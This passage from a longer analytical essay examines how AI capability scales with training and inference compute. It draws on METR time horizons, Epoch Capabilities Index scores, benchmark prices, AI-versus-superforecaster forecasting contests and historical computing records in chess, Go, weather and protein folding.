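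Epoch AI also argues that the inference cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on them.

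The falling price weakens Ord's case that inference costs will remain a burden, but it does not show that returns to compute are any better. The price is falling because of better methods and cheaper hardware, whereas Ord's slopes describe how much performance improves when a given method uses more compute. Matching last year's best performance therefore costs much less, but each further gain over today's best is still expensive.

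Higher spending per task can also mean that models are doing longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* compares the cost of a model's work with what a human would charge. A person charges about twice as much for a task twice as long, so a model whose cost also doubles remains just as competitive. By this measure, returns worsen only when the model's cost grows faster than the length of the task. The essay predicts that every model will reach such a point. It suggests that beyond that point, doubling the length of a task that is easy to check might take eight times the inference compute.

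The essay says most progress in 2025 probably came from doing longer tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost, but its charts use invented data. A reader suggested testing this directly by checking whether inference costs have been doubling faster than time horizons.

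## The record of frontier models set against their compute and cost

Each new frontier model differs from the last in size, training text, methods and length of reasoning all at once, so released models are weak evidence about what caused an improvement. But they are the only evidence at the largest scale, and they show what developers got for their compute and money.

### How fast compute and methods have grown

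The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, slightly faster than Forethought's estimate of fourfold. No public estimates of training compute exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so this growth rate is an assumption for them.

Estimates of progress in methods vary far more. Forethought estimates threefold a year, based on Epoch AI's data, while Aaron Scher estimates about 60-fold, based on models released from 2023 to 2025. Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach a given benchmark score, which measures how little compute developers need to catch up. Developers who are catching up can train their models on a stronger model's answers, an option the first developer to reach that score did not have.

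Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* assumes that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth in training compute, combined with a threefold annual gain from better methods, would produce that rate.

### How fast capability has grown

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. The line for models without a reasoning phase, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises about 6 points a year. Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the record has risen about 14 points a year. The line for reasoning models also starts 4.7 points above the other one, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace.

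In another analysis, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024 and found that scores rose about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. That analysis included models from as early as December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain. The estimate for the recent period therefore depends less than the earlier one on choices such as which models to include.

The other long record is METR's time horizon. This table combines ECI scores with the horizons that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives for the same models:

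| Model | Release | ECI (90% interval) | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 12 hours |

METR's time horizon doubles about every seven months in the series that starts in 2019 and about every three months for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's revised figures from early 2026, puts the recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

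The ECI's straight-line rise is consistent with the horizon's exponential growth. The ECI is built on logistic curves, so each extra point multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor, and a straight line on the index means exponentially growing odds. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and earlier scores can shift by a few points when it refits the index.

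### The exponents these growth rates imply

Suppose the horizon H grows as a power of some input X, so that H is proportional to X^e. If H grows by a factor h each year and X by a factor x, then

e = ln(h) / ln(x)

An exponent above 1 means that each added unit of the input lengthens the horizon by more than the one before, and an exponent below 1 means diminishing returns. The next table is calculated from the growth rates above, with fivefold growth in training compute throughout. The sixfold figure for progress in methods lies between the published estimates.

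| Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | Training compute alone (5×) | Methods 3× (15× in all) | Methods 6× (30× in all) | Methods 60× (300× in all) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 3.3× | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 4 months | 8× | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 3 months | 16× | 1.72 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, returns to training compute appear to increase, while returns to effective compute diminish. At an exponent of 0.77, doubling the horizon takes about 2.5 times as much effective compute.

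Neither figure isolates the effect of compute. The figure based on training compute alone also includes all the gains from better methods and from extra reasoning at the time of answering. The one based on effective compute depends on an estimate of progress in methods. The threefold estimate comes mostly from work on pretraining. If a new kind of reinforcement learning doubles the horizon but hardly affects prediction error, it raises h and leaves x almost unchanged, which makes the exponent too high. Scher's 60-fold estimate probably has the opposite bias, because it includes savings available only to developers who are catching up.

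The same arithmetic applies to the ECI, where returns are roughly logarithmic. Fivefold growth a year is 0.70 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a gain of 14 points a year is about 20 points per tenfold increase in training compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the gain is about 12 points per tenfold increase in effective compute.

Redwood Research measures capability in standard deviations of human ability and also estimates logarithmic returns, with each tenfold increase in effective compute adding a little over one standard deviation. Part of its evidence is that GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored higher by 1.2 standard deviations on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT and 1.0 on the quantitative part of the GRE. Redwood Research says its estimate has "huge error bars", and exams are a poor guide to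 how well a model would do a job.

Each additional standard deviation of performance improves a person's rank by a larger factor. In a profession of two million people, going from one to two standard deviations above the median moves someone from about rank 300,000 to rank 50,000, a sixfold improvement. Going from three to four moves them from rank 2,700 to rank 63, a 43-fold improvement. Returns that are logarithmic when measured in standard deviations can therefore be much better than logarithmic when measured in rank.

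### Gains that did not come from training compute

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Yet its ECI score was 12.4 points higher, a difference Epoch AI describes as equal to an average year of progress at the frontier. An exponent based on training compute would be negative for these two models. Better methods, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning must have more than made up for the smaller training run.

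Some of those gains may be hard to repeat. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. This prediction is supported by Ord's argument that reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up only while it used little compute. Extrapolating from a doubling time measured during that period would overstate later growth.

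Longer reasoning doesn't explain all of the recent progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that when Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its 50% time horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier study by the same group, with data up to April 2026, had predicted that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough, because the tasks differ from METR's and Astra came close to solving all of them. But it suggests that models have also improved quickly when they can't use extra inference compute to write longer answers.

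A better way to isolate training compute is to compare models from the same family. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on two trillion tokens, and every size of Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion. Within each family, the compute therefore grew in proportion to the number of parameters, while the methods stayed nearly the same. Epoch AI's list of ECI scores makes it possible to work out what the extra compute achieved:

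| Comparison | Increase in training compute | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, 7 billion to 70 billion parameters | 10× | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion to 70 billion | 8.8× | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion to 405 billion | 5.8× | 3.5 | 5 |

At these rates, fivefold growth in compute would add between 3 and 11 points a year, while the frontier gained 14. The smallest gain comes from the largest models, which suggests that returns may be worse than logarithmic when the recipe is fixed. However, that gain is very uncertain because the 90% intervals for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap. The training text also didn't grow with the models, and Meta used the largest Llama 3.1 model to improve the smaller ones, which would narrow the gap between them.

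In their study of attainable test scores, Zhang and colleagues compared a curve that depends on pretraining compute with a single fixed score for models of every size. Each was meant to lie above 98% of newer models. The fixed score missed that share by 3.6 percentage points on average and the curve by 2.2, so knowing a model's compute reduced the error but left much of it. The models tested came out before most of the growth in reasoning.

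### Problems with measuring longer tasks

METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a logistic curve to its results on tasks that people have also completed. The fit requires some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could put only a loose upper limit on its ability. Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 12-hour estimate.

The apparent speed of progress depends heavily on where in that interval the true figure lies. GPT-5, released in August 2025, six months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about three hours. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, the doubling time between the two releases was about eight months. If it is 12 hours, the doubling time was three months, and if it is 66 hours, less than six weeks. David Rein of METR warned that such measurements are extremely noisy. METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable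 on that set of tasks, so its data for the newest models couldn't show whether growth was speeding up or slowing down.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

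The growth in time horizon from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 lies mostly in this easy range. Later gains came in a harder range, yet the horizon grew faster. If the uncertain estimates for the latest models are roughly right, Fithian's result suggests that progress sped up after 2024 by more than the slope of METR's chart shows.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. A computer scores the tasks, no other agents are involved, and few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample. These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12-hour job. They are weaker objections to using the chart to compare models, because every model faces the same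 tasks, though the comparisons apply only to work similar to those tasks.

In November 2026, METR responded to some of these problems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new collection has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

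Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because it works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The exponents in the table above may therefore be too high for work where success is slow or difficult to judge. However, the results on judgment show that performance is lower, which doesn't necessarily mean it improves more slowly. METR would need to give the same tasks to several generations of models to measure the rate of improvement.

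### The falling price of a fixed level of performance

Prices include everything that developers pay for, so they can be used even when compute figures are unpublished. But a company can also change its prices because of competition or its profit margin, so prices measure compute only indirectly.

The price of matching an older model's performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI tracked prices per token on six benchmarks over three years. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, and the rates for other levels of performance ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The fastest declines came in the final year of the data, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not continue.

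A price per token overstates the savings if newer models use more tokens to answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the cost of running whole benchmarks in *The Price of Progress*, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. To estimate how much of this came from better methods, they looked only at open models, where competition keeps profit margins low, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. The price still fell about threefold a year. This rate matches Forethought's figure for methods, but it measures savings in running models, not in training them.

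### The rising price of the best performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has come from using more expensive models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is an example. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, the model cost $9,940 to run through the Intelligence Index, a group of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, compared with $4,970 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 64.9, which was 3.5 points, or about 5.7%, higher than Opus 4.8. The cost doubled because Anthropic had doubled the price per token, so the two models must have used about the same number of tokens.

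Whether 3.5 points is a small gain depends on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Fable 5 scored 53%, over seven points more than Opus 4.8. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional work, Fable 5 was rated 1,932 and Opus 4.8 was rated 1,890. On the usual Elo scale, a 42-point lead means people would prefer the higher-rated model's work about 56% of the time.

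The index is also unstable. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* recounts that Artificial Analysis revised it twice within about a week in September. Claude Fable 5.1 began with a score of 66 and GPT-6 Astra with 61, and after both revisions each had 53, although neither model had changed. At that score, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, mainly because Astra wrote fewer tokens. Because two companies can reach the same score at such different costs, the cost of one new model is a poor guide to the lowest cost of that performance.

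High prices at the frontier may not last long either. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are OpenAI's own figures. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from using fewer tokens. If the figures are right, a better result became cheaper in about two and a half months because the model improved, not because spending on the old model brought better returns.

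METR has tried to measure the returns to spending directly by comparing how much an AI agent improves something with how much people would improve it on the same budget. As the budget grows, the agent's gains tend to flatten sooner than people's. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement, and above it people achieve more for the same money.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the first test used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's estimated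 rate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

The six models' expenditure horizons, the budgets at which an agent's returns fall behind a person's, ranged from zero to $3,300. METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain because much of the volunteers' time went into ideas that failed. Still, only the two newer models had a meaningful expenditure horizon, so the horizon had risen between generations.

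## Forecasting contests on world events

Forecasting contests directly test how well a system predicts, because each forecast can be scored objectively against the outcome of a world event, such as an election or a change in the oil price. The usual measure of output is the Brier score, where lower is better. The inputs are training compute, inference compute and recent information about the world.

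### The limit set by chance

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it a probability p. The expected Brier score is

q·(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·p² = q·(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A perfect forecaster sets p equal to q, which removes the second term but not the first. If the true probability is 0.7, the best expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no amount of compute can improve it. This floor resembles the irreducible loss in predicting text.

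A score therefore means little without some idea of how predictable the questions were. An average of 0.081, for example, would be the best possible if every event had a true probability of about 9% or 91%. The true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can tell how much of a good forecaster's remaining error is avoidable.

The floor also depends on the information available. In *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers went back over 230 events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders on such a market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The market's average score improved from 0.597 in the first third of an event's history to 0.438 in the last third, as news arrived. (These scores add up the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so they are higher than ordinary Brier scores.)

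Chance also makes good forecasters hard to tell apart. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their expected scores differ by only 0.01, and it takes about 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on one set of questions.

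### ForecastBench and the compute trend of 2024

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Software generates its dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%.

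Five hundred members of the public and 39 superforecasters (people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate) made forecasts on 200 of the questions. The superforecasters' median forecasts scored 0.096 and the public's scored 0.121. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when it was given the market's or website's own forecast on market questions. Without those forecasts, the best model score was 0.136.

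Karger and colleagues found that the models' scores improved roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute (r = −0.67, p = 0.046). The fitted score, where lower is better, falls by about 0.028 for every tenfold increase in compute. It reaches the superforecasters' score at about 6.5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 30 times the training compute of GPT-4.

That projection is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 9.7×10^25 to 8.7×10^28 FLOP, a factor of almost 900. The correlation and its p-value imply a sample of only about nine models, which also differed in age, training text and methods. The line also can't continue past about 2×10^30 FLOP, where it reaches a perfect score of zero.

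### How the gap closed

By October 2025, the gap had narrowed. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.131 for GPT-4. They adjusted these scores for question difficulty because models released at different times answer different questions. They measured difficulty by the squared error of the market's forecast for market questions, and estimated it with a statistical model for dataset questions.

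The best models improved by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend gave parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the 2024 line predicts an improvement of about 0.020 a year, close to the measured rate. Methods also improved over the same period, so this agreement doesn't show that compute caused the gains. If compute did cause them, each additional unit helped less, because compute grew rapidly while the yearly gains stayed steady.

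Some of the models' apparent skill came from copying market forecasts. GPT-4.5 was shown these forecasts, and its own correlated with them at 0.994. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the number it had been shown. Models without access to market forecasts started further behind but improved faster on market questions, by about 0.036 a year.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, gathers recent information, makes forecasts with several models and uses another model to combine them. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

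The institute tested whether each system's accuracy differed from that of the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but the tests could have missed a real difference. The institute acknowledged that its confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the evidence supported parity better than an AI lead.

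Parity came about four months before the projected date, but this doesn't confirm the 2024 projection for compute. The training compute of the newest closed models is unknown, and the leading entries also use search and combine several forecasts.

### The dispute over the human baseline

The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the newer systems have answered entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* raised this problem before the July announcement. It reported concerns that many questions favour systems with quick access to data, and that with enough entries, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment has a stake in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are reasonable.

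Bold guessing makes luck matter more in forecasting contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions that all depend on one election with even odds. A system that bets everything on one winner does very well half the time and very badly the other half, so it has a better chance of topping a leaderboard than a system that reports even odds.

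The difficulty adjustment partly answers the objection about different questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) cites simulations in which adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' mix of market questions had helped them. Correcting for it changed their average score relative to the market from −0.0173 to −0.0179, where a negative number means a smaller error than the market's. The mix therefore made little difference, but only 57 of their market questions had resolved, too few for a precise comparison.

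The leaderboard's headline figure can also mislead. Since March 2026, it has shown a Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score)

where a higher number is better and always answering 50% gives 50. Between April and August, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. The benchmark expresses their adjusted score relative to the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. Comparing an AI system's index in August with the superforecasters' index in April would therefore exaggerate the human lead.

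### Market prices in the prompt

On market questions, ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus compared runs of the benchmark's own basic models with and without this price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, their median index was 68.1, but copying the price unchanged would have given them 70.9.

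Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. With so many tests, some entries will appear to beat it by luck, so Dominus used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries did worse than the market and none did better.

Dominus describes these 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown. However, the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each forecast with the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer than the one shown and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. In a direct comparison with the price shown, which is fairer to the entrants, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than copying that price.

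Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that their uncorrected results deserve attention because other people had singled them out in advance. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

The superforecasters also saw market prices, so access to prices alone doesn't explain why AI systems have caught up with them. But both started from a good forecast, and matching the superforecasters at improving it doesn't show that a system could match them on questions where no market exists.

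A system's forecasts can also add useful information to the market's, even when they are less accurate. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater on 1,610 forecasts about events in actively traded markets. The system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, where lower is better. An average of the two with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106.

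Small improvements in Brier score can be worth more than they appear. If a trader knows an event's true probability, the expected profit on a one-dollar contract is the gap between that probability and the price. The trader's advantage over the market in Brier score is the square of that gap. An advantage of 0.01 means an expected profit of ten cents per contract before fees, and an advantage of 0.0001 means one cent. So if the Brier score gains from compute shrank a hundredfold, the profit from them would shrink only tenfold.

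### People and machines on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old baseline by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

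| Round | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four rounds but had almost disappeared by 2026. In the summer round, the p-value was 0.935, which is consistent with equal skill. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. These results support the claim of near-parity better than ForecastBench does, because they don't depend on forecasts from 2024.

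In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered topics including the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction.

The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It beat bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A developer can therefore build a winning bot cheaply by using existing models, although Liang's estimate excludes what AI companies spent on training those models.

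The cup is weaker evidence of parity with the best human forecasters, because they may not enter it. It also rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favours a system that can check the news constantly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the old baseline on ForecastBench. The results of that round do not appear to have been published yet.

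### Gains from larger models, search and ensembles

The best forecasting systems combine a language model with search and several rounds of forecasting, so their scores don't show how much the model itself contributes. Alur and colleagues changed these parts separately, using ForecastBench questions from July 2024:

| Change to the system | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---:|---:|
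| Letting the model search for news and choose its own queries | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Adding a supervisor that searches again where the ten disagree | 0.1140 | 0.1125 |
| Moving cautious forecasts closer to 0% or 100% | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

On the same questions, the superforecasters scored 0.1110. At the slope of the 2024 line, improving from 0.1230 to 0.1076 would take about 3.6 times the training compute. This comparison is rough because the slope is uncertain and the two studies weighted the questions differently.

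These tests used past events, so search results could have revealed some outcomes. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results did. When they changed every forecast that had many suspicious search results to 50%, the average Brier score got worse by less than 1%.

The test on live markets avoided this problem. On 64 markets that closed in August 2025, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The second score is much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. A model has no information about events after its training unless it can look them up, so more training compute doesn't replace current news.

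Averaging several forecasts uses more inference compute, and its returns shrink quickly. If independent runs on the same question have variance v around their mean, averaging k runs reduces that variance's contribution to the expected score to v/k. Five runs remove 80% of the error from this variance, and going from five to fifteen removes only another 13%. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a large improvement from one run to five and a modest one from five to fifteen. In the table, averaging ten runs improved the score by 0.0042, so unlimited further runs would improve it by only about another 0.0005.

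Averaging forecasts removes random scatter but not mistakes they all share, and adding weak forecasters can make the result worse. In the summer Metaculus round, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far below the top ten bots' −0.3.

Improvements from other methods don't always carry over to a different system. Murphy tried a supervisor similar to that of Alur and colleagues, but it did worse than a simple average. Recording the evidence in structured notes raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 with Gemini 3 Flash, Google's lighter model, but made no clear difference with GPT-5.4.

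Without those notes, the three models scored between 70.2 and 71.2, and the lighter Flash did as well as Pro. All three had search and could see the market price, which probably hid differences between the models. In an earlier test of the same kind, a baseline that used only market prices and historical frequencies, with no language model, scored 69.9.

Ye and colleagues compared 12 models without showing them any prices. Each model made its forecasts once from memory and once with tools for searching dated news and running code. These are five of the models, with scores on the same summed scale as before:

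| Forecaster | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.896 | 0.699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.805 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.586 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.698 | 0.564 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.650 | 0.554 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Market price | 0.498 | 0.498 |

Tools helped every model, and GPT-5.4 with tools did better than GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Stronger models still did better when all had tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 0.058 to 0.032. Part of the lead without tools may come from knowledge that a model can also find by searching. No model beat the market, although traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive.

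Across the 12 models, improvement as an event approached was more strongly correlated with how much new evidence a model recorded (0.74) than with how many searches it ran (0.31). When GPT-5.5 could keep notes from one date to the next, its cost per forecast fell from $5.85 to $3.90, with no clear change in accuracy.

Training on relevant examples can also improve a model's forecasts without making the model larger. Ye and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on forecasting sessions by a 235-billion-parameter model. Its score on later events, where lower is better, fell from 0.924 to 0.749, partly because it learned to use its tools more often.

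None of these experiments varies training compute alone, so they can't confirm the slope of the 2024 line. They show that search can matter as much as a newer model. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. At the rate Bastani and colleagues measured, six months of progress improves the Brier score by about 0.008.

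### Long-range and conditional questions

AI systems have shown their skill mainly on events a few months away. ForecastBench includes some forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its first questions date from 2024, so most of the long-range ones have not resolved. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this rigorously.

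Forecasting skill can also be measured by how far ahead someone can predict events. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, a fivefold difference in range. Measuring AI systems the same way would show whether more compute extends the range of their forecasts, even if their scores on short-range questions have nearly reached the limit set by chance.

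Questions about how events are related have been harder for AI. The 2024 version of ForecastBench paired questions and asked for the probability of each combination, such as a recession and a record stock market high. GPT-4o, the best model on these questions, scored 0.130. Karger and colleagues estimated the superforecasters' score at 0.076 by multiplying their separate forecasts as if the events were independent. This estimate probably understates human ability, since people could have allowed for connections between the events.

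Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if a particular party wins an election. An Astral Codex Ten essay describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the essay thought that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions and would improve gradually. The institute is working on a benchmark to measure the gap.

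Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be enough to choose a policy. For example, crashes might be more common after one party wins because voters prefer that party when the economy is already weak, not because its policies cause crashes. To advise on a decision, a system would have to separate the effect of a choice from the circumstances that lead people to make it.

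## Decades of computing records in chess, Go, weather and protein folding

AI systems have competed in forecasting contests for only a few years, but computers have played chess and predicted the weather since the 1950s. The records in these older fields cover much larger increases in computing power than the record of language models.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects records of computing power and performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five fields, performance improved steadily as computing power grew exponentially.

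### The records of five fields

The chess data start with a program from 1957 and end with Komodo 13.1, which competed in the 2019 computer championship. Computing power is measured as the number of positions a program examines per second, which grew by about 38% a year. The output is the Elo rating, which measures playing strength from results against rated opponents. The Go data start in 1990, and computing power in Go roughly doubled every year.

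Thompson and colleagues studied temperature forecasts by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose computing power grew almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of NOAA's three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017.

The protein data come from CASP, a contest in which teams predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the measured shape. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable figures for computing power in only five cases. They also studied how often BP's exploratory offshore wells struck oil or gas. They had planned to include three other oil companies but found the data too sparse or implausible.

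Most of these figures measure hardware speed in operations per second. If a program has a fixed time for each move or forecast, this speed is proportional to inference compute. The figures don't include total training compute, which matters for recent Go programs.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
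| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 | 0.30–0.36 °F smaller error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

At the past rate of improvement in weather forecasting, cutting the error in three-day forecasts from 3.0 to 2.0 degrees would take about a thousand times the computing power. If that trend continued, the error would reach zero after a billionfold increase in computing power from 2017, so the trend must flatten before then.

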